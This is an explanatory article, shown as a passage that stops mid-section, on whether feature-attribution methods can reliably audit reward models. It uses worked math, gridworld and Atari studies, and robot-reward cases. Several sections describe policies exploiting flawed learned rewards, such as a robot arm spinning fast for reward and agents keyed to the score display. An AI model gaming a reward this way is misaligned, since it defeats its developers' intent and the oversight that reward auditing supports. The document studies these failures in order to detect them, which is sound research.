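# Can post-hoc feature attribution be trusted for auditing reward models?

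## What feature attribution computes and what an audit of a reward model must find out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The policy therefore tends to learn whatever earns a high score, including the reward model's mistakes. If long answers or apologies earn extra points for no good reason, the policy starts to write longer answers and apologize more.

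An audit of a reward model should establish what the model rewards before anyone relies on it. Reading the model's parameters is impractical, since there are often billions of them. An alternative is feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for its share in a model's output. The methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished model and require no change to how it was built. An auditor could run one of them on a scored response to estimate how much each word contributed to the score.

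*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the attribution method LIME and tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME put much of the weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had picked up a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. A reward model can have the same defect, and auditors hope attribution will reveal it as easily.

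Whether that works depends on what the attribution methods compute and what the auditor needs to know, which are easy to confuse.

### From preference pairs to a score

People find it much easier to say which of two pieces of writing is better than to give one an absolute mark. Reward models therefore learn from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which is correct but also far longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the preference. A reward model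 has to infer that from many thousands of such pairs, and it may do so wrongly.

To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number that the model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response, $y_w$, to the second, $y_l$:

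$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs.

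*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports how well reward models predict human preferences. Paid labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The reward models trained on these pairs predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The score therefore estimates noisy preferences, and it could depend substantially on cues that merely accompany good answers.

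The formula has a consequence that matters a good deal for attribution. Suppose someone alters a reward model so that it adds five points to every response whenever the prompt contains the word "please". Both responses in any pair gain five points, and the five points vanish in the subtraction. The same happens with any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone:

$$\big[r(x,y_w)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_l)+f(x)\big]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

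The altered model fits the preference data exactly as well as the original. The policy is usually trained to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that two reward models that differ only by a function of the prompt, as these two do, lead to the same best policy under this objective. The level of the scores is a convention, and the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

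A score of 3.2 on its own therefore means very little. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley et al., 2024) makes this point against standard explanation techniques, which assume that the output can be interpreted, and explains comparisons between responses instead. An auditor who divides a single score among the words of the prompt and response could find that "please" in the prompt contributes five points, even though this changes no preference between responses and has no effect on the trained policy. The auditor should instead explain the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt, because the five points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

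*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, reports that one preference dataset has by far the longest responses and that the reward model gives high scores to both responses in that dataset's pairs. The model may reward length, but the scores may also be high because the responses answer different prompts from those in the other datasets, and pairwise training does not fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. The high scores fit both explanations, which could be distinguished by comparing the scores of a longer and a shorter answer to the same prompt.

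Developers no longer use learned reward models for everything. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends using a program as the judge wherever one can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Learned reward models remain for questions such as whether a response is helpful. *Rufus-Air* follows this division and scores open-ended quality with an openly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and a penalty that grows with the length of the response. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another open model, describes a variant in which a reasoning model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the developers convert its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. Developers therefore now use reward models mostly where no one can look up the right answer, and this also makes flaws in the models hardest to notice.

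### LIME, Shapley values and gradients

Let $f$ be the quantity to explain, such as the score of a response with the prompt held fixed, or a difference between two scores. Crediting a feature with part of $f$ requires comparing the actual input with an input in which the feature is absent. Someone has to decide what "absent" means, and for text there is no obvious answer. A method's baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that it uses for this comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey several dozen methods and conclude that none is free of such assumptions.

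LIME begins with one input and makes many altered copies of it, each with a random selection of words missing. Let $z_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing. LIME obtains the model's output $f(z)$ for every copy and fits a linear model $g(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$ by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(z)^2/s^2}$$

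Here $D(z)$ is the distance from the copy to the original text, and $s$ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance, so copies close to the original count most. The term $\Omega(g)$ limits the number of words in the explanation. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. The baseline for text is the same text with words deleted, and the reward model's training data will rarely have included anything like it.

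Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $M$ be the number of features. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the set $S$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. The Shapley value averages this contribution over all orders in which one could add the features one by one:

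$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values for a model's output. It defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. The baseline is then the average output over the data, and the attributions add up to the difference between that average and the output being explained. The expectation is difficult to compute properly, so many versions fill in the missing features as if they were independent of the present ones, which makes the estimates inaccurate when features are correlated. The number of sets also doubles with every added feature, so a 200-word response has far too many to try them all. One version, Kernel SHAP, samples the sets and runs LIME's regression on them with different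 weights, which would give the exact Shapley values if every set were included.

Gradient attribution needs no altered copies. It takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature,

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x$ now stands for the input as a list of numbers. (For text, these are the numbers in the vectors, or embeddings, that represent the words.) The plain gradient has no baseline at all. It measures how the output responds to a tiny change at the input as it stands, which can be a poor guide to how the output got there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Put in terms of rewards, let $x$ be the number of apologies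 in a response, and suppose that the first one earns a point and further ones earn nothing. In a response with two apologies, the gradient assigns no credit to apologising.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the apology example, the line passes through the rising stretch, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. The usual baseline for images is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all the embeddings to zero, though they concede that this matches no valid text.

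Integrated gradients satisfy a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Shapley values also satisfy completeness, with $v(\varnothing)$, the output with no feature present, in place of $f(x')$. The plain gradient does not, and LIME generally doesn't either. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it constrains only the total. For example, suppose a score equals the smaller of two merits, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole point to the smaller merit, while Shapley values assign half a point to each. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between them somewhat subjective. They also argued from a list of desirable properties that integrated gradients are the natural choice in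 their class of methods. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supports the claim more rigorously with four different sets of axioms. These results are of limited help to an auditor, because the axioms justify a rule for dividing credit and the auditor wants to know something about the reward model.

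Completeness means that if the auditor holds the prompt $x$ fixed and uses another response $y'$ as the baseline, the attributions add up to $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Preference training gives meaning to this kind of difference. Choosing a baseline for a reward model therefore amounts to choosing which response to compare against. The total can be read as a preference between two answers if the baseline is a real answer, but a row of zeros is something that no labeller ever judged.

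### A reward with two features

A small example shows how much the conventions can matter even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a response can be polite or not and correct or not. The reward is 0 for neither, 1 for politeness alone, 2 for correctness alone, and 4 for both, which is one more than the sum of the rewards for each alone.

There are two orders in which to add the features. If politeness comes first, it raises the reward from 0 to 1, and correctness then raises it from 1 to 4, so the contributions are 1 and 3. If correctness comes first, it contributes 2, and politeness raises the reward from 2 to 4, which is another 2. The Shapley values are the averages:

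$$\phi_{\text{polite}}=\frac{1+2}{2}=1.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{correct}}=\frac{3+2}{2}=2.5$$

The two attributions sum to 4, the whole reward. Many people would instead start by removing one feature at a time from the full response. Without politeness the reward falls from 4 to 2, a loss of 2. Without correctness it falls from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. These losses sum to 5, more than the whole reward, because each removal also loses the extra point for having both features, so that point is counted twice.

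The gradient methods need a reward that varies smoothly between the four cases. The simplest is $r=p+2c+pc$, where politeness $p$ and correctness $c$ each run from 0 to 1. LIME needs a weight for each case, and here the weights are 1 for the full response, ½ for a response missing one feature, and ¼ for a response missing both.

| Method | Politeness | Correctness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline with neither feature | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
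| Integrated gradients, same baseline | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| LIME | 1.67 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain gradient at the full response | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley values, baseline polite but wrong | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If LIME weights all four cases equally, its figures change to 1.5 and 2.5. If it gives almost no weight to the response that lacks both features, they approach 2 and 3. The last row uses the same reward and response, but politeness gets an attribution of zero because the rival response is also polite.

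None of the rows is an error, but the effect of politeness on this reward model's score depends on whether the answer is right. Politeness adds 1 point to a wrong answer and 2 points to a right one. The Shapley value of 1.5 is the average of the two and matches neither case. An auditor who worries that a policy will add courtesies to answers that are already correct needs the figure of 2, which they can get by removing the politeness from a correct response and scoring it again.

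### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

With two features, one can write down the reward for every case and check the attribution against it. Nobody can do this with a real reward model, so people are strongly tempted to judge an attribution by whether it looks sensible. This confuses two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and an explanation can have either one without the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people.

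Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Users' success at a task is no better as a test of whether the explanation reflects how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output.

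Suppose that the attribution for the answer about South Africa puts most of the credit on "Cyril Ramaphosa". An auditor will be inclined to accept it, because the name should get the credit. But an unfaithful method that happens to give names and nouns high scores would produce the same attribution for a reward model that rewards only length, so the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model rewards the name. Jacovi and Goldberg, who give the example of a judge reading an explanation of a prediction about reoffending, think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails, and it is more sensible to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and purpose. Researchers have devised several tests for this, which do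 not always give the same result.

### Four questions for an audit

"Faithful enough" has no content until someone says what the explanation is for. An audit of a reward model has four different things to find out:

1. Does the score depend on a named cue, such as length or an apology?
2. In which direction does the cue move the score, and how strongly?
3. Which cues affect the score that nobody has thought of?
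4. Would a policy trained on this score exploit them?

Attribution can only partly answer Question 1, even though this looks like the easiest question for it. A feature that never changes the output has a Shapley value of exactly zero if the value is computed exactly, so a nonzero value points to some dependence. But a value of zero doesn't show that the output is independent of the feature. If politeness adds a point to wrong answers and takes a point from right ones, the two contributions cancel in the average and the Shapley value is zero, although the score depends on politeness in every case.

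Answering Question 2 requires a sign and a size. The size should be in units of score difference, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a probability of being preferred. If two responses are otherwise tied, a cue that adds one point gives the response containing it a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The two-feature example showed that the size also depends on the rest of the response, so an auditor will want to measure the effect over many prompts and report its spread, rather than rely on a single response.

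Attribution has the most obvious appeal for question 3. To test a cue directly, somebody must first name it. Jiang and colleagues, for example, have a language model rewrite responses along fifteen attributes, among them verbosity, assertiveness and harmlessness, and record whether the reward model's preference flips. The list can be revised, but any attribute missing from it stays untested. Attribution needs no such list, and LIME identified the word "Posting" without anyone having to suspect it first. However, the cue must be contained in one of the features. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No choice of present and absent patches can explain this, because every patch has the tone. Length and tone of voice are spread across a text in roughly the same way, and they are among the things a reward model is most likely to get wrong.

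Question 4 concerns a policy that does not exist yet. The theory at least gives an idea of the stakes. For the usual training objective, Rafailov and colleagues give the form of the best policy $\pi^*$ in terms of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a number $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. For two responses to the same prompt it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

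A cue worth half a point has only a small effect on predicted preferences, raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. But with $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the response with the cue by $e^{5}$, or about 148. Real training stops short of this optimum but shifts the policy in the same direction, so a cue that looks negligible in an attribution chart can come to dominate what the policy writes.

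The auditor would also have to know how often the reference model produces the cue, because if it almost never does, even a factor of 148 may leave the cue rare. The reward in the formula's exponent is also that of the responses the policy will eventually write, which may contain the cue ten times. Liu and colleagues describe how a policy can drift away from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model there. An attribution computed on today's responses measures the effect of one apology in an ordinary answer. To learn whether the tenth apology still earns points, the auditor has to score a response that has ten.

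## The first audit by saliency map: reward functions in gridworlds and Atari games

Researchers first tried this kind of audit on computer games, where a program computes the true reward, so they could compare it with what a model had learned. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied attribution methods to learned reward functions to see whether they could find flaws before anyone trained a policy on them. When a policy fails, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training went badly, and inspecting the reward function directly avoids that problem. Michaud et al. also expected objectives to stay simpler than the behaviour that achieves them, just as a passenger may know the car is going to the airport without being able to predict any of the driver's turns.

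A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ in a game scores the transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. In these games a state is an image, and researchers usually draw an attribution over an image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Michaud and colleagues used two kinds. One shows the size of the plain gradient at each pixel. They made the other, an occlusion map, by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed.

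The reward functions were trained on transitions from an expert player, each labeled with its correct reward. This is much easier than learning from preference pairs, which don't include reward values, so one would expect few mistakes.

### A gridworld in which the goal disappears

In the gridworld, an agent moves around an 11 × 11 greyscale image toward a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The program computes this reward by finding the goal's position in the earlier image, $s$, and checking whether the agent is there in the next image, $s'$. It needs $s$ because an agent standing on the goal hides the goal in $s'$.

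The learned reward function gave the right outputs on these transitions, but its gradient was large for the pixels of $s'$ and far smaller for those of $s$, so it could not be following the program's rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it instead output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise. The two rules always agree in the training data because the goal is hidden exactly when the agent is on top of it.

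The map did not contain this rule. It showed which image mattered and left the researchers to work out how, so they made transitions by hand to test their guess:

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | negative |

The results fit the guess, and the last row also indicates that the output keeps falling as more goals come into view. Testing these inputs is the gridworld counterpart of rewriting a language model's response and scoring it again. The tests established what the reward function does, while the gradient map saved the researchers from having to try every possible change. Unlike any auditor of a language model's reward, the researchers could also read the true rule in the program's code, which is how they knew that ignoring $s$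 was suspicious.

Michaud and colleagues built a second gridworld with goals in two corners, where the learned reward is about 0 when the agent reaches a goal and slightly negative the rest of the time. Although this reward function is wrong, policies trained on it earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct one. An agent that reaches a goal covers it, which leaves one fewer goal in view and raises the learned reward, so the best plan is still to reach a goal quickly.

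The flaw could cause failures in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn a true reward of zero.

### The score display in Seaquest

For the Atari games, the researchers used occlusion maps because the relevant objects on the screen span many pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, blurring the ball had the most consistent effect on the predicted reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the most salient region was the score display.

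Both games show a score, but Seaquest updates it in the same time step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. The Seaquest reward model therefore only had to detect that some pixels in the corner had changed, without reading the digits. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier, as they had expected from the saliency maps.

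Other researchers already knew about this shortcut. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) masked the score so that their reward networks could not use it. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) reports that Atari reward models often depend mainly on the score and recommends masking it.

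Michaud and colleagues then trained policies on both the true and the learned rewards, with and without the score shown. The last column below gives the ratio of the two returns.

| Game | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
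| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

An auditor with only the two maps would have approved the Breakout model and rejected the Seaquest model. But without the score display, the policy trained on the Seaquest model came closer to its benchmark than the Breakout policy did, so the maps did not predict which policy would do worse. These results are not enough to conclude that the Seaquest reward was better, because the table gives one figure per condition with no measure of spread, and the Seaquest return fell by almost half even under the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display.

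Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input) and Guided Grad-CAM (which combines gradients with a coarse map from a late layer of the network). They found that all four performed poorly in their setting. The paper gives no figures and does not define "poorly", so the result is weak evidence against any one method. It is still a reason not to choose a method by its axioms, because the plain gradient, which lacks completeness, proved more useful than two methods that have it.

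### Maps as hypotheses

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) had already examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing policies. Of the 46 claims it collected from 11 papers, only three (7%) came with any further experimental evidence. Some claims could not have been tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

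Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new screen, whereas blurring produces pictures that the game could never show. One of the claims was the popular belief that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, the gaps they have opened in the wall of bricks. A saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel, but when the researchers mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, the pattern did not move with it.

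Atrey and colleagues' second case resembles Seaquest. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because it died earlier, but the salience of the score stayed nearly the same. The map correctly identified something that mattered to the agent but gave almost no information about how it mattered. Their third case tested the impression, from watching the maps, that enemies become more salient as they approach. Measurements showed no substantial relationship between distance and salience, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

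They advise writing each claim in a form that an experiment can refute: X is salient, therefore the agent has learned a representation of Y, which results in behaviour Z. The gridworld audit fits this form well. Its claim is that the later image is salient, therefore the reward function has learned to detect missing goals and will output 1 if someone deletes the goal.

Brown and colleagues show what happens without the last step. Their appendix contains occlusion maps of learned Atari rewards. It came a year before the work of Michaud and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply such methods to reward functions. Brown and colleagues took the maps to suggest that the networks were learning relevant features. In Hero, a maze game, the map highlighted the player's character, an explosion and a wall, which all seem relevant, but the policy trained on that reward scored 0, while the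 best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the map highlighted mainly the ball, but the reward model had learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. Both maps were plausible, and nobody would have found these problems by looking at them.

Saliency maps can be quite informative when researchers also test them by changing the input. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up salience per object for Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. Agents from two of the algorithms had about 60% of their salience on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two. Changing the colour of the bricks made the first pair fail almost completely at some stages of training but did not harm the second pair, while changing the score display and the wall affected none of them. The recolouring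 test thus confirmed the fragility that the maps had suggested. However, these agents were policies, so a change in output was already a change in behaviour, whereas a flaw in a reward function does harm through the policy trained on it.

### Why different rewards can share a best policy

In a hypothetical corridor, an agent starts three squares from a goal. A bonus adds one point to its reward for each step toward the goal and subtracts one for each step away. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 3 extra points. An agent that first steps back and then walks four squares forward also collects 3 (−1 + 4), so the bonus changes the reward for every step without favouring either route.

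This is an example of potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called the potential (in the corridor, minus the distance to the goal), and add its change to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less; in the corridor it is 1. Over a whole episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

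$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the policy does not affect the starting state $s_0$, and the other term vanishes in an endless discounted episode if the potential is bounded. (In episodes that end, the designer sets the potential of the final states to zero.) Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this and a partial converse: apart from rescaling, no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment. For instance, if the designer of the corridor forgets to deduct points for steps away from the goal, the agent can collect points forever by pacing back and forth.

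A saliency map of $R'$ would correctly highlight the agent's position at every step, because $R'$ depends on it. An auditor who reported this dependence as a flaw would be wrong about its effect on the policy, since the shaping term doesn't change which policies are optimal. The "please" example from the previous section is a one-step case of this. If the prompt is the starting state and the complete response is a single action that ends the episode, the shaping term reduces to $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt.

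Potential shaping doesn't account for everything Michaud and colleagues found, though. In the gridworld with two goals, the learned reward looks roughly like the true one multiplied by a small positive number and shifted down, which preserves the best plan there, but this doesn't explain the noise in the Seaquest outputs. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, describe a way to distinguish harmless differences from real errors. They search over potentials for the simplest reward function equivalent to the audited one, for example one that is close to zero on most transitions, and visualise that instead. For deliberately shaped gridworld rewards, this roughly recovered the originals. Rewards learned from preference comparisons stayed noisy, and they conclude that these contained real errors. They also point out that even a strictly equivalent reward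 may be easier or harder to learn from in practice, so training may not find the best policy that the two rewards share.

Another option is to compare sequences of actions instead of explaining single transitions. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automatically generate pairs of short action sequences that start in the same state and then diverge, and show the average reward of each. They trained a neural network on these pairs as a stand-in for a human reader, then had it predict the reward for new sequences. Its predictions had a correlation of at most about 0.6 with the reward function's actual outputs. This is an early result, tested on one reward function in one gridworld without human subjects.

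### Large flaws, small flaws and the policy

Reward accuracy does not always predict policy quality in language models either. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions, with other language models as graders. On one set of medical questions, the grader GPT oss 20B agreed better with the reference judges than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Very weak graders could still do harm. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. The effect of a bad reward evidently depends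 a lot on the policy that learns from it.

Michaud and colleagues call saliency maps conservative, meaning that the maps highlight the major differences along with many irrelevant ones. Those false alarms only take up an auditor's time, but a map can also make a faulty reward model look sound. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula. In one task, a robot has to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The reward model picked the better of two attempts 97.6% of the time on new pairs, but it had learned to favour a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a small distance. It therefore gave even more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. A heat map of gradient sizes would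 highlight the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which is the feature an auditor would hope to see highlighted.

In another task, a robot arm has to reach a target. The reward model was right on 96.6% of new pairs, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun very fast. This behavior scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy that reached the target scored 3.4. The gradient map showed only a slight positive slope for the speed of the joints, which came from a slight correlation in the training data. But the policy controlled the speed, and a slope of 0.01, to take a made-up figure, adds 0.01 to the reward at a speed of 1 and a whole point at a speed of 100. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically.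 They could tell that the slight slope mattered because they had already trained the policy and could see how fast it made the arm spin.

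## When explanation methods disagree about the same prediction

Tien and colleagues could check their gradient map against a robot arm they had already trained. An auditor who has only the reward model may instead run several attribution methods on one response and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed.

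The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree when they had different top features, ranked them in a different order, or gave a feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards the refusal of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. Different numbers alone did not count as disagreement. All but one interviewee thought the numbers were not comparable across methods, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output.

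### Measuring disagreement on one reward score

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four of them compare the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those with both. The other two measures use the whole ranking. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

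$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features.

This invented example uses another answer to the question about South Africa's president and a simple reward model that scores it by counting words. "Ramaphosa" adds 2 points and "source" adds 1.2. Each "sorry" subtracts 0.2 and each "the" adds 0.1. The word "perhaps" contributes $g(h)=2h-h^2/2$ points if it occurs $h$ times, which gives 1.5 points for one, 2 for two, 1.5 for three and 0 for four, so each "perhaps" after the second lowers the score. The answer contains "perhaps" and "the" three times each, "sorry" twice, and "Ramaphosa" and "source" once each. The table gives the plain gradient for each word count, and integrated gradients from a baseline with none of these words.

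| Word | Plain gradient | Rank | Integrated gradients | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| source | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| perhaps | −1.0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| sorry | −0.2 | 4 | −0.4 | 4 |
| the | 0.1 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 |

For $k=3$, feature agreement is 3/3 because both methods have the same top three words. Sign agreement is 2/3, and rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3. Over all five words, the rank correlation is $1-12/120=0.9$ and pairwise rank agreement is 9/10. The two methods give opposite signs for hedging, which is probably what an auditor would want to know about. An auditor who compared only the top words, or only the rank correlation, would miss this and think the methods agreed.

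### How much disagreement researchers have found

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input). For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that more would hardly have changed the results, so random error explains little of the disagreement they found.

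| Data | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 7 features of criminal defendants | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | With the neural network, 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| German Credit: 20 features of loan applicants | The same four types | Generally more disagreement than on COMPAS |
| AG News: sentences from news articles | LSTM, an older type of text network | Rank agreement on the top 11 words below 0.1 for most pairs |
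| Photographs | ResNet-18, an image network | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP on large image regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels |

On both tabular datasets, the methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about logistic regression. They disagreed to a similar degree about each of the two tree models, which allow only LIME and Kernel SHAP because they have no gradients.

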